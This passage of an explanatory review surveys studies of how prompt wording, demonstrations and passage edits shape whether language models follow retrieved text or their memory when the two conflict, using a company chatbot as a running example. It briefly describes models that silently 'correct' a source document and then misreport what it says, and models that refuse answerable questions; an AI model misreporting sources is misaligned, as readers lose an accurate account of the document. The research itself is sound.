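Companies that publish ready-made prompts rarely measure how often models follow them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023), three years before the *RAG-Stress* experiments. They used thousands of questions, compared with Kioxia's ten, and found that a model follows a passage more reliably when the prompt asks what a speaker named Bob thinks than when it asks what is true. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use their templates.

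### Swapping the answer inside a passage

Zhou and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They then replaced the answer with a random name of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. Researchers call this *entity substitution*. A passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show now named Bosco as the performer instead of Lady Gaga. The rest of the passage stayed the same, so it still mentioned the performer's latest album, *Joanne*, which is Lady Gaga's.

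The researchers kept only the questions that a model had already answered correctly from memory. This left 2,773 questions for their main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but only 121 for the smallest of the four OpenAI models they compared. On these questions, larger models switched to the passage's answer more readily. Over the full set of questions, though, larger models gave more memorised answers, simply because they had memorised more.

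The base template consists of the passage, the question and "A:", with no grounding instruction. The team tried three additions to it, plus a combination:

| Template | What it adds | Planted answer | Memorised answer | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 59.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| Attributed | "based on the given text" after the question | 71.9% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Written instruction | "read the given information and answer the corresponding question" | 74.2% | 16.0% | 17.7% |
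| Opinion | "Bob said" before the passage, "in Bob's opinion" after the question | 79.4% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Opinion and instruction | Both of these | 79.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% |

To produce the written instruction, a language model generated candidates from a few solved examples, and a program kept the one that scored best on trial questions. None of the wordings forbids outside knowledge or specifies which source to follow when sources conflict. As written, they are milder than the library defaults that rule out "prior knowledge".

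The last column is the usual measure in this field. If $p_o$ is the share of replies that contain the original, memorised answer and $p_s$ the share that contain the substituted one, the *memorisation ratio* is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

For the base template this gives 32.1 / (32.1 + 59.0), or 35.2%. A model that always followed the passage would score 0.

The ratio leaves out replies that contain neither answer, at least 8.9% of the total here, so a prompt that made a model refuse most questions could still get a good ratio. Searching replies for names also can't distinguish asserting an answer from rejecting it. In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) print a reply in which a model credits the score of *Titanic* to "James Horner, not John Williams". A simple search would find both the memorised name and the planted one, so they don't count a planted answer that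 the model explicitly rejects.

### What the wording changed

The phrase "based on the given text" cut the ratio by more than half, and the opinion template cut it by more than two thirds. Adding the written instruction to the opinion template lowered the ratio a little further, but did not make the model give the planted answer more often (79.1% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the opinion template alone). The ratio fell because the model gave fewer memorised answers and more replies that were neither memorised nor planted.

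The new wordings did little harm when the passage was right. On the same questions with unedited passages, 92.1% of replies contained the correct answer under the base template and 90.5% did under the combination.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the passage is reliable and always count "Bosco" as the right answer, so a lower ratio means only that the model is more faithful to the passage.

### Solved examples in the prompt

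Developers often put a few solved examples, or *demonstrations*, before the real question. Zhou and colleagues used up to 16, choosing those most similar to the question. Adding examples with ordinary, unedited passages raised the base template's ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%. Even the combined template's ratio rose to 29.3%, about three times its level without examples.

In an ordinary example, the passage and the model's memory usually agree. The example's answer could have come from either one, so the example doesn't teach the model to rely on the passage. Zhou and colleagues suspect something like this, since Natural Questions consists mostly of well-known facts from Wikipedia. The examples did teach the model how to phrase its answers. The share of replies that matched the planted answer exactly, with no extra words, rose from 6.2% to 35.1%, even though fewer replies contained that answer.

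*Counterfactual demonstrations* remove the ambiguity because each example pairs an edited passage with an answer that follows the edit, so the model can get the right answer only by reading the passage. With these examples, the base template's ratio fell to 7.0%, and the opinion-and-instruction template's ratio fell to 3.0%, the lowest in the experiment. The examples alone lowered the ratio more than the best wording alone. Other researchers had already trained models on similarly edited passages, but putting them in the prompt was new.

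The examples came from the same collection as the test questions and contained the same kind of edit, which probably made the result look better than it should. A model might have learned to spot out-of-place names in Wikipedia text without becoming more faithful to documents in general. Tarn could write a few examples using invented handbook pages, but it would need to test them on real pages.

### Relation extraction and unanswerable questions

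The wordings had much less effect on relation extraction, a task in which the model reads a sentence and chooses the relation between two named people, places or organisations from a list. To create a conflict, Zhou and colleagues put the original names into a sentence that expressed a different relation. The best template lowered text-davinci-003's ratio only from 22.5% to 15.9%, and "based on the given text" raised it to 24.6%.

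For Llama-2-7B-chat, a much smaller model from Meta, the ratio on relation extraction fell only from 81.6% to 72.8%, although the same template had cut its ratio on Natural Questions from 44.6% to 15.1%. The model could follow the edited sentences, as shown by the drop in its relation extraction ratio to 16.2% when it was given counterfactual examples with no special wording. Perhaps it didn't understand the task from the prompt alone, which would limit what a grounding instruction could do. Without examples, its overall score for choosing relations stayed below 15 out of 100 under every template.

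To test whether the model abstains when the context lacks the answer, the team used 113 multiple-choice news questions from RealTime QA, with documents from a web search. They added "I don't know" to the choices and made it the correct answer for the 50 questions that the documents didn't cover. On these, text-davinci-003 chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the base template and 87.8% with the opinion-plus-instruction template. With every template, it answered all the questions that the documents covered.

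The written instruction alone reached 81.6%, which is hard to explain from its meaning. The automatic procedure had selected "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs" for this task, but a prompt without examples contains no such pairs. The instruction also doesn't mention the documents or the option of not knowing. Some of the benefit of an instruction may come from its presence, or from chance features of its wording, rather than from its meaning.

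With three examples and the combined template, Llama-2 correctly abstained on 91.8% of the uncovered questions, but it got 43.5% of the covered questions right, compared with 88.7% without examples. Much of its high abstention score came from choosing "I don't know" whether or not the question was covered.

### Why asking for Bob's opinion might work

Zhou and colleagues based the opinion template on how people answer questions. People can often answer a factual question from memory, but to answer a question about Bob's view, they have to look at what Bob said. Zhou and colleagues infer from the model's answers that the template makes it pay more attention to the passage, but they didn't measure attention inside the model.

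The template also changes the question. Lady Gaga did perform the halftime show, but "Bosco" is the correct answer to who performed it in Bob's opinion, and a model could give that answer even if its memory strongly favors Lady Gaga. On this view, the passage and the model's memory no longer conflict, because the model only has to report a claim.

The results give each explanation some support. The written instruction only tells the model to read and leaves the question unchanged, yet it halved the ratio, so changing the question can't be the whole explanation. The opinion template did even better, and other work suggests that models handle a person's belief separately from the facts. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, gave 15 models a false statement that James or Mary believed, then asked whether James or Mary believed it. The models correctly said yes 80.7%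 of the time, but only 54.4% of the time when the user held the false belief ("I believe that…"). Bob is a third person, so the template happens to use the form that models handle better. Even with that form, they failed on almost a fifth of questions whose answers were in the prompt.

Attributing a claim to somebody does not in itself make a model adopt it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims about the colours of familiar things, stated either firmly (grass is "definitely purple") or as "an unverified rumor", then asked for the colour. Across all the questions, the model chose the false colour 90% of the time after a firm claim and 14% after a rumour. The questions asked what colour the things were, not what the source said, and the model usually answered from memory when the source was doubtful. A rumour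 is a worse source than Bob, so the comparison is loose. Still, it makes attribution alone an unlikely cause of the gain from Zhou and colleagues' template, and suggests that the phrase "in Bob's opinion" matters more. Testing each half of the template separately could have settled this, but Zhou and colleagues report only the two together.

If the change of question does explain much of the gain, a chatbot's users need to know about it. Suppose Tarn wraps its handbook pages in the opinion template and the search returns the page with the mistyped notice period. The chatbot answers "three weeks", which accurately reports what Bob said. But the employee doesn't see the prompt that mentions Bob, and reads the answer as company policy.

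### How the false passage is made

The Bosco passage was easy to distrust because it went on to describe Lady Gaga's album. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such leftovers had made models seem more resistant to contradicting passages than they are. They compared two kinds of false passage on the same collection of questions. They made the first kind by swapping names, as earlier researchers had. For the second, they asked ChatGPT to write a new passage supporting the false answer, then used a separate program to check that the passage supported it.

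One swapped passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." Asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., despite an instruction to use the passage. The eight models in the study often answered from memory in such cases, and the larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna did so more than the smaller ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at detecting incoherent passages. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite effect of size among OpenAI's models.

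Most of this resistance disappeared with the newly written passages. One of them stated that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing a government website and a royal palace. When models received two such passages and none supporting the remembered answer, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, and no model exceeded 15.8%. Zhou and colleagues reached 9.1% only with their best template and no examples, so their wordings may have partly made up for clumsy passages. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results can't be compared exactly.

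Name-swapping can produce a coherent passage. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) swapped the answer in short statements and threw out any item where the edit left a trace of the original answer or created an unintended contradiction. Given no instruction about how to use the passage, six open models chose the false answer on 75.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without context. Leftover clues therefore seem to matter more than the editing method.

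Models again tended to give their memorised answer when a second passage supported it. With one passage supporting each answer, GPT-4's memorisation ratio rose to 65.4%, and it was still 50.3% when the false passages outnumbered the other by two to one. The order of the passages also affected at least some models. Llama2-7B gave its memorised answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when it came last. This could be a problem for Tarn. If the search returns both the old handbook and the new one, the model may favour 12 weeks because the old page agrees with what it memorised.

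### Opinion prompts on later models

Opinion prompts still help on newer open models, though by very different amounts. Anand and colleagues tested the combined opinion-and-instruction prompt on ConFiQA, a collection of questions with edited passages. On questions that needed a single fact, it cut the memorisation ratio of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.8% to 18.0% and that of Mistral-7B from 28.0% to 19.0%. Llama's ratio fell less, from 51.8% to 39.8%, when the answer depended on several linked facts, one of them edited.

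Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, used the same approach as a baseline for other methods. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the passage on 46.7% of 137 questions without this approach and 55.5% with it, a difference of 12 questions. All three models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

The opinion prompt's earlier success with unanswerable questions did not carry over to GPT-4o, a larger model. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) built question sets from Singapore government policies and removed the entry that answered each question. With their own version of the opinion prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 32% to 39% of the questions, depending on how the system supplied the remaining entries. With a prompt that told it to rely strictly on the context and to abstain when information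 was missing, it abstained on 49% to 61%. In the 2023 test, "I don't know" was one of the printed choices, but GPT-4o had to volunteer it. This may explain why telling the model to abstain worked better than the opinion prompt.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested more recent commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, on fluent false news passages written by a model. Their baseline prompt told the model, in a conflict, to "provide the answer you believe is correct". Another prompt asked it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to "use the context as the primary basis for your decision". On events from before the models' training ended, switching from the baseline to this prompt raised the rate at which GPT-5.1 gave the passage's false answer from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's rate from 33.9% to 87.0%. The rise was largest on questions that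 the models had answered correctly from memory. Asking a model to check a passage evidently offers little protection when the same prompt tells it to rely mainly on that passage.

A simpler prompt, "Prefer the context over your own knowledge when they conflict", raised the rate from between 82% and 95% to about 97% in all five models that received it. This is weak evidence that the prompt can override a model's memory, because the questions concerned events after the models' training had ended. The models could answer at most a tenth of such questions from memory, so the instruction seldom had a memorised answer to override.

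Both recent studies also found drawbacks that a memorisation ratio would not show. With true passages, the checking prompt lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained. Wang and colleagues tested an instruction to use only context that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. It roughly halved models' errors on passages that were true but concerned the wrong year, place or person, mostly because the models abstained. The models also answered fewer questions correctly when given the right passage.

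## Strict and permissive prompts compared on the same questions

The 2023 wordings, including the one about Bob's opinion, all pushed a model to rely on the passage. Other researchers have compared instructions that favour the passage with instructions that favour the model's own knowledge, using the same question and passage for both.

### ClashEval: how wrong the passage is and how sure the model was

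In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues measured how whether a model relies on a retrieved passage or on its own memory depends on the size of the error in the passage and on the model's confidence in its own answer. They tested six models from 2024, which are now outdated.

Their 1,294 questions covered drug doses, Olympic records, news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question came with a passage that contained the answer, and the team made several versions of the passage with false answers. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to three different degrees. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

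One question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives. The correct answer is 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory. It changed its answer to 1976 or 1965 when the passage gave that year, but stayed with 1975 when the passage gave 1899 or 2053. Across the whole collection, models used the passage less often the further its value was from their own answer. This gives some protection against absurd errors, but less against plausible ones such as Tarn's "three weeks".

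Claude Opus had a context bias of 31.3%, compared with GPT-4o's 60.8%, meaning it less often gave the passage's false value when only its memory was right. Yet it stuck to a wrong memory about as rarely, in 4.2% of cases compared with 4.1% for GPT-4o. So a model can be better at resisting false passages without being worse at accepting true ones. In a comparison that added four related documents to the prompt, GPT-4o's rate of adopting the false value fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its use of correct passages fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Tests with a single passage may therefore exaggerate how easily a false one misleads a model.

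Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by averaging, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities it gave to the words of its closed-book answer. Models followed the passage less when this average was higher. The slope of the relationship ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the type of question. With a slope of −0.45, a model that gave its own answer a probability of 0.9 would be 18 percentage points less likely to follow the passage than one that gave it 0.5.

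All these results come from a standard prompt modelled on those in LangChain and LlamaIndex: "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question." The team also wrote a strict prompt, which begins "You MUST absolutely strictly adhere to the following piece of context" and rules out previous knowledge, and a loose one, which invites "reasonable judgment based on what you know". They compared the three on GPT-4 only. Under the loose prompt, GPT-4 used the passage less, and its use of the passage fell more steeply as its confidence rose. The loose wording seems to have made the model's answers depend more on its confidence. The result was published as a plot for this one model, so it can't establish how large the effect is in general.

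### RAG-Stress: two opposite rules for fifteen systems

Zhou and colleagues measured the difference in October 2026 with RAG-Stress. (This is not the Zhou who led the 2023 experiments.) They tested seven commercial models, four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and four search agents, which are models trained by trial and reward to run their own searches. The team turned off live search and supplied fixed documents.

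The questions came from three public collections: TriviaQA, SearchQA and HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts. The team added 1,000 questions from the US medical licensing examination and 1,000 in Chinese from its Chinese counterpart. Each question had a passage supporting the right answer and a copy of that passage with one assertion changed.

The strict clause makes the documents "the primary source of truth" and tells the model to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The permissive clause lets the model use the documents when they help, but tells it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". The rest of the prompt is the same. Neither clause forbids outside knowledge or mentions declining to answer.

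This permissive clause goes further than Kioxia's because it lets memory override the retrieved text in some conflicts. The experiment therefore compares two opposite rules, and doesn't measure the effect of adding either one to a prompt that has neither. The phrase "well-known facts" also suits trivia better than company documents. Tarn's notice period isn't a well-known fact, so a model could reasonably treat it as outside the exception.

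The main measure is the *misleading rate*. Let $K$ be the set of questions that the model answered correctly with no documents, and $F$ the questions in $K$ for which, given the edited passage, its reply contains the planted answer and not the right one. Then

$$\text{misleading rate} = 100 \times \frac{|F|}{|K|}$$

Suppose Tarn asks a model ten handbook questions, and the model gets eight right from memory. Tarn then supplies a page with a planted error for each question. On those eight, the model keeps the right answer four times, gives the planted answer twice, names both answers once and gives some third answer once. The misleading rate is 2/8, or 25%. The other two questions don't count, even if the model now gives the planted answer to both, because it didn't get them right from memory. Unlike the memorisation ratio, the misleading rate counts replies that match neither answer in its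 denominator.

The table gives each group's average rate, strict first and permissive second.

| Systems | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | SearchQA | Medical, English | Medical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models | 21.9 / 9.8 | 25.5 / 12.2 | 18.9 / 8.5 | 24.0 / 11.1 | 23.1 / 10.8 |
| Four small open models | 37.0 / 24.5 | 42.7 / 25.3 | 35.3 / 22.6 | 40.3 / 23.4 | 44.9 / 26.7 |
| Four search agents | 48.0 / 37.5 | 49.9 / 40.0 | 45.5 / 35.5 | 49.9 / 40.1 | 51.1 / 41.8 |

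The strict rate was higher than the permissive rate for all fifteen systems on every dataset, by an average of 10.9 points on SearchQA, 11.8 on TriviaQA and 13.5 on HotpotQA. Among the commercial models on TriviaQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates (15.9% strict, 5.9% permissive), and HY4-Preview had the highest strict rate (29.8%, compared with 13.1% permissive).

The search agents adopted more planted answers under the permissive prompt than the commercial models did under the strict one. Training that rewards a model for using search results might cause this, but the agents differ from the commercial models in many other ways. Each system's rate also covers only the questions it could answer from memory, so small differences between systems mean little.

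### Accuracy when the passage is true

On the three general sets, Zhou and colleagues found that the strict prompt brought hardly any gain on true passages to offset these losses. With these unedited passages, the two prompts differed in average accuracy by less than one point on each set, although the difference for individual systems ranged from 3.6 points in favour of the permissive prompt to 4.4 in favour of the strict one. On the medical questions, the strict prompt was more accurate in every group, by 0.1 to 5.4 points.

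Other strict wordings can lower accuracy even when the passage is correct. Wang and colleagues found that, given the true passage, six open models chose the correct answer on 98.7% of questions with an ordinary prompt, but on 91.3% with an instruction to use only context that applied to the question. The models abstained in only 0.8% of replies under that instruction, so the lost answers were mostly wrong choices. The instruction combined several conditions, including when to abstain, and Wang and colleagues can't tell which one lowered accuracy. RAG-Stress used a single priority clause, which gave the models less to misapply.

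### Paraphrases, positions and flawed edits

Developers seldom use a study's exact wording, so Zhou and colleagues rewrote each clause twice and tested the versions on 300 questions with two models. One strict paraphrase called the documents "the primary authority for your answer". The gap between strict and permissive prompts stayed within 10.8–11.6 points for one model and 7.8–9.3 for the other.

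This stability applies to sentences that mean nearly the same thing. Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, compared a more varied set of ten ways to get a model to accept a passage, including direct commands, role-play and fiction. Their ranking changed from model to model. An instruction to answer "based on the context" came fifth of ten for Llama-3.1-8B and last for Gemma-2-9B.

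The misleading rate also depended on where the false statement appeared in the passage. Averaged over the fifteen systems, the strict rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% when the planted answer was near the end, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The order was the same on HotpotQA and SearchQA, though not for every system. In the smaller check with two models, moving the answer from the middle to the end raised the strict rate by 10.9 and 9.6 points, about as much as switching from the permissive to the strict clause raised their average rates (10.8 and 9.3 points). Unlike the choice of clause, the position of an error in a retrieved page is usually outside a developer's control.

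In earlier work, clumsy edits had made models seem to rely on memory more than they did, so six people checked 1,000 of the edited passages. They judged that 88.1% supported the planted answer, kept the relation in the question, read fluently and didn't reveal the right answer. Counting only those passages widened the average gap slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

### What the models answered instead

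Commercial models had a misleading rate near 20% under the strict prompt, but they may have disobeyed the instruction on only part of the other 80% of questions, since some of those replies weren't answers from memory.

Zhou and colleagues list among their measures the share of replies that kept the right answer and the share that hedged, but they report neither figure for the fifteen systems. They had people read 150 replies that the scoring program had matched to neither the right answer nor the planted one. Of these, 71 hedged, 64 gave a different answer, and 15 gave the right or planted answer in a form the program missed. Because the team chose equal numbers of replies from each category, the sample can't show how common hedging was overall.

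The team edited one passage in the prompt and left the other documents unchanged, but they don't report whether any of those documents still supported the right answer in the main runs. If one did, a model that answered correctly may have been relying on that document rather than its memory.

In a separate audit of 500 TriviaQA questions, the team avoided this problem by taking the other passages from unrelated questions and checking that they contained neither the planted answer nor the right one. Under the strict clause, Llama-3-8B gave the planted answer on 64.5% of the questions it knew, compared with 38.3% in the main TriviaQA runs, and Qwen3-8B did so on 63.8%, compared with 33.5%. This increase would be expected if the untouched passages in the main runs often supported the right answer. But the audit also used compressed copies of the models and a different selection of questions,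 and it included no commercial model.

When a prompt lets the model abstain, many replies that avoid the false answer planted in the retrieved text are refusals. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) told a compressed Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information", then altered up to all three retrieved passages. The model lost 35.7% of its previously correct answers with one passage altered and 72.0% with three. With all three altered, however, only 15.2% of replies contained a planted value, while 62.9% abstained. Some replies did both, quoting the false value and then declining to answer. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only 37 different questions, but they show that a low rate of planted answers need not mean that the model relied on its memory.

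### Harmful override and beneficial correction

The audit also measured the benefit of the strict clause. *Harmful override* is the misleading rate, averaged here over three positions of the edited passage among the documents. *Beneficial correction* is the share of questions the model got wrong from memory but right with the true passage.

| Model | Instruction | Harmful override | Beneficial correction |
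|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Strict | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Permissive | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Strict | 63.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Permissive | 54.2% | 72.9% |

The strict clause raised harmful override by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen, both much larger differences than chance would likely produce. Beneficial correction changed by −2.1 points for Llama and +0.1 for Qwen, which could be due to chance. When the passages were true, the models gave the planted answers at most 0.3% of the time, so the edits caused the harm.

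The permissive clause probably corrected as many errors as the strict one because it lets a model keep its remembered answer only when the passage conflicts with a well-known fact. A model that had just failed a question probably had low confidence in its own answer, and ClashEval suggests that models with low confidence accept the passage anyway. A strict clause should help most when a model is confident and wrong. Tarn's old 12-week leave figure could be such a case, but a trivia set contains few facts that have recently changed. The audit is therefore a weak test of whether a strict prompt corrects outdated answers, which is the main reason a company might write one.

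The gap matters more when the search returns false passages more often. Suppose Tarn's chatbot receives 1,000 questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, and 50 of them come with a false passage. With a gap of 12 points, the strict prompt would produce six more wrong answers on those 50, or about 11 instead of 5 at the commercial models' average TriviaQA rates. The other 950 questions come with true passages, and a one-point difference in accuracy on them would change nine or ten answers. The measured differences for individual systems are often larger than one point, and they favor the strict prompt in some systems and the permissive prompt in others. Tarn would have to test its own model on its own pages to learn which prompt produces fewer errors.

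Lai and Huang found a permissive prompt that reduced false answers without this drawback, at least on older events. They warned the model that the passage might be "deliberately misleading" and told it to put its own knowledge first. Their baseline prompt already allowed the model to give the answer it believed. Even so, on questions GPT-5.1 could answer from memory, the warning reduced how often it adopted the false answer from 33.1% to 12.9%. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 63.2% to 29.8%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point for all five models.

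The warning helped less when the events were newer than the model, which then had little relevant knowledge to favor over the passage. On these questions, o4-mini gave the false answer 75.2% of the time with the warning and 82.3% under the baseline, and the warning lowered its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

### Should a model follow a passage that seems false?

All these measures count the planted answer as an error, whereas the 2023 experiments counted it as a success. Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a passage contradicts something the model has memorised.

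Dinh Ho and colleagues assume that the document should take priority. A person who supplies a document and asks for an answer from it expects that answer, and the document may be there to update or correct the model. A model allowed to override the document may reject true updates along with false statements, because both can contradict its memory in the same way, as Tarn's new 16-week leave and the mistyped notice period do. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly from memory and 97.1% with the right article, so a model that often rejected recent news would lose most of the benefit of the search.

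GPT-4o's confidence is an unreliable guide to its accuracy on ClashEval's questions about names. It assigned its closed-book answers an average probability of 0.85, but only 44.5% of them were right.

A model that overrides a document can also misreport it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that silently correct their source text, gives the example of a document that claims 2 + 2 = 5 and a summary that says the document confirms 2 + 2 = 4. The summary gets the sum right but misleads the reader about what the document says. Suppose the Tarn clerk who maintains the handbook asks the chatbot what the notice page says. If the model answers "eight weeks" from its memory of the old rule, the clerk won't find the typing error.

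Models seem to reproduce implausible material when the task is plainly to report it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn structured data into sentences in four languages. On a five-point scale, text written from false data scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness than text written from true data.

The case for weighing the reliability of retrieved text starts with people who ask about the world and never see the document. In 2024 Google's search summaries recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, but one page was a forum joke and the other a satirical article, and users hadn't asked what those pages said.

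Their general argument is mathematical. Score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, and let $\pi$ be the share of passages that are right. Any rule that ignores $\pi$ has an expected score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when every passage is right and $S(0)$ its score when every passage is wrong. Plotted against $\pi$, this is a straight line. Always following the passage gives $2\pi - 1$. If a model's memory is right 80% of the time, always answering from memory gives 0.6 whatever the passages are like. The lines cross at $\pi = 0.8$, so the passage is the better choice above that point and memory below it. Someone who knows $\pi$ can at least switch rules at the crossing, and so never does worse than either fixed rule. Evidence about individual answers can improve the score further.

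Pham Van and Tran tested this with questions about facts stored as links between people, places and things, changing only whether the supplied link was right, missing, wrong or competing with a false one. With a Qwen model, methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 (out of 100) on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Their own system matched or beat the best alternative at every mix of right and wrong contexts, but they had told it the true share of right ones, which few operators know for their own documents. The advantage also disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

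Allowing a model to use its memory was not enough to make it weigh the sources well. On questions the Qwen model could answer unaided, it was right only 8.2% of the time when given a wrong context and a prompt that merely allowed it to use its own knowledge. The figure rose to 67.0% when the researchers had it first write down what it knew as separate notes. Wu and colleagues also got better results by using a procedure than by trusting the model's judgment. They collected GPT-4o's answers with and without the passage, ranked each answer's confidence against other answers of the same kind, and kept the one that ranked higher. Accuracy on questions where at least one source was right rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, though the model also stuck to wrong memories about four times as often. Some decoding methods, which change how a model picks each word, try to weigh the sources as the model writes.

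The two positions conflict less if the instruction specifies the model's task. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats strict adherence and factual truth as separate user intents, with a different right answer for each. On that view, a model that gives the planted answer under the strict RAG-Stress clause has done what the developer asked, and the developer is responsible for choosing a clause that suits the documents.

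A model can also serve both purposes by reporting the document's claim and adding a note of doubt, which *Emergent Unfaithfulness* classes separately from silent correction. Tarn's employee would read that the handbook gives three weeks, with a warning that an earlier rule gave eight. The short-answer format of RAG-Stress does not allow such a reply, and models may not give one even when they can. Lai and Huang took 31 questions on which o4-mini had switched from a correct answer to a planted one, and asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the planted answer on 27 of them, and its replies did not mention its earlier answer or point out a conflict.

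## When the passages do not contain the answer

A search can return the wrong pages, or the collection may not cover the question. A model that then answers from memory despite a strict prompt has given an *unsupported answer*, even if the answer is correct. The opposite error is a *false refusal*, in which the model says it can't answer even though the right page is in the prompt. A prompt that reduces one of these errors often increases the other, so a test that counts only one can make a poor prompt look good.

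### Questions with no facts, or with the wrong ones

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, by Arquimedes Canedo of Siemens, compared prompts that restrict a model to the supplied facts with prompts that don't. It made the comparison with correct facts, with wrong facts and with no facts. Canedo used 125 questions about Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". The six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, normally received up to 50 of these facts with each question. In the test with wrong facts, they received facts that belonged to a different question.

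The strict prompt told the models to answer "using only the provided facts" on a line beginning "Answer:" and to list the facts they used. It contained no instruction to abstain. The permissive prompt told them to use the information "along with your own knowledge".

Canedo scored the answers by F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of the correct one. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the correct answer, and $R$ the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the answer, then

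$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "16 weeks", the reply "16 weeks paid" has $P = 2/3$ and $R = 1$, so it scores 0.8. The reply "12 weeks" scores 0.5 because one of its two words matches. "I don't know" and "a month" both score 0.

| Facts in the prompt | Restricted to the facts | Free to use memory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
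| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

With no facts, a second strict wording, "Base your answer exclusively on the facts provided below", lowered the score further, to 0.019.

Canedo first reports the 0.299 as the permissive prompt's score, but later attributes it to a third prompt, a plain instruction to "answer to the best of your knowledge", and marks the permissive prompt without facts as "not run". This discrepancy matters little for the comparison with 0.035, because either prompt lets the models use their memory. It matters more for the comparison with 0.231, because the change of prompt could explain some or all of the 0.068 drop that would otherwise be attributed to irrelevant facts harming recall. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with irrelevant facts than with none.

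The score of 0.231 came almost entirely from memory. With the wrong facts and the permissive prompt, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. Most questions about Tarn's private documents would fall into the second group, so a permissive prompt would produce few correct answers when the search failed to find the right document.

The near-zero strict scores don't prove that the models abstained, because F1 gives a refusal and a completely wrong answer the same score. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator. Canedo interprets the strict score when the supplied facts are wrong as models declining to answer, but also warns that models don't signal such errors, and gives no count of refusals.

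### A finding that Canedo retracted

An early version of the experiment seemed to show that supplying correct facts makes models worse at hard questions. The models with facts received the strict prompt, which told them to use only those facts. For the comparison group, Canedo removed the facts and also that instruction, which seemed pointless without facts. The models with facts scored 0.082 lower than those without on questions that required three linked facts, and 0.338 lower on questions that required four. Canedo concluded that facts written out as text interfere with multi-step reasoning.

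However, the two groups differed in their instructions as well as their facts, since only one was allowed to answer from memory. When Canedo gave both groups the strict prompt, supplying facts raised the score by 0.268 on the three-fact questions and by 0.147 on the four-fact ones. Only 12 questions needed four facts, and that gain could be due to chance. Canedo withdrew the original finding.

The error showed up on the hard questions for two reasons. They came from a different collection than the easy ones, and the models knew more of the answers, scoring 0.427 without any facts compared with 0.231 on the easy collection. The "correct" facts were also often incomplete. They included every correct answer for 76 of the 82 easy questions but for only 16 of the 43 hard ones. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the supplied facts concerned Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and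 Alex Salmond. A model under the strict prompt could not answer that question properly, but a model in the comparison group could try to answer from memory. Part of the apparent harm from context therefore came from using a strict prompt when the context lacked the answer.

Context may still hurt in some cases, despite the retraction. On the four-fact questions, the models scored 0.425 with facts and the permissive prompt, and 0.545 with no facts and the plain instruction. But the prompts differ here too, and the facts contained the answer for only four of the 12 questions.

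Tarn could easily make the same mistake. If it tested its chatbot with the handbook and a strict prompt, then tested the bare model with neither, it couldn't tell how much of any difference in the results came from the handbook.

### What a strict prompt costs when the facts are correct

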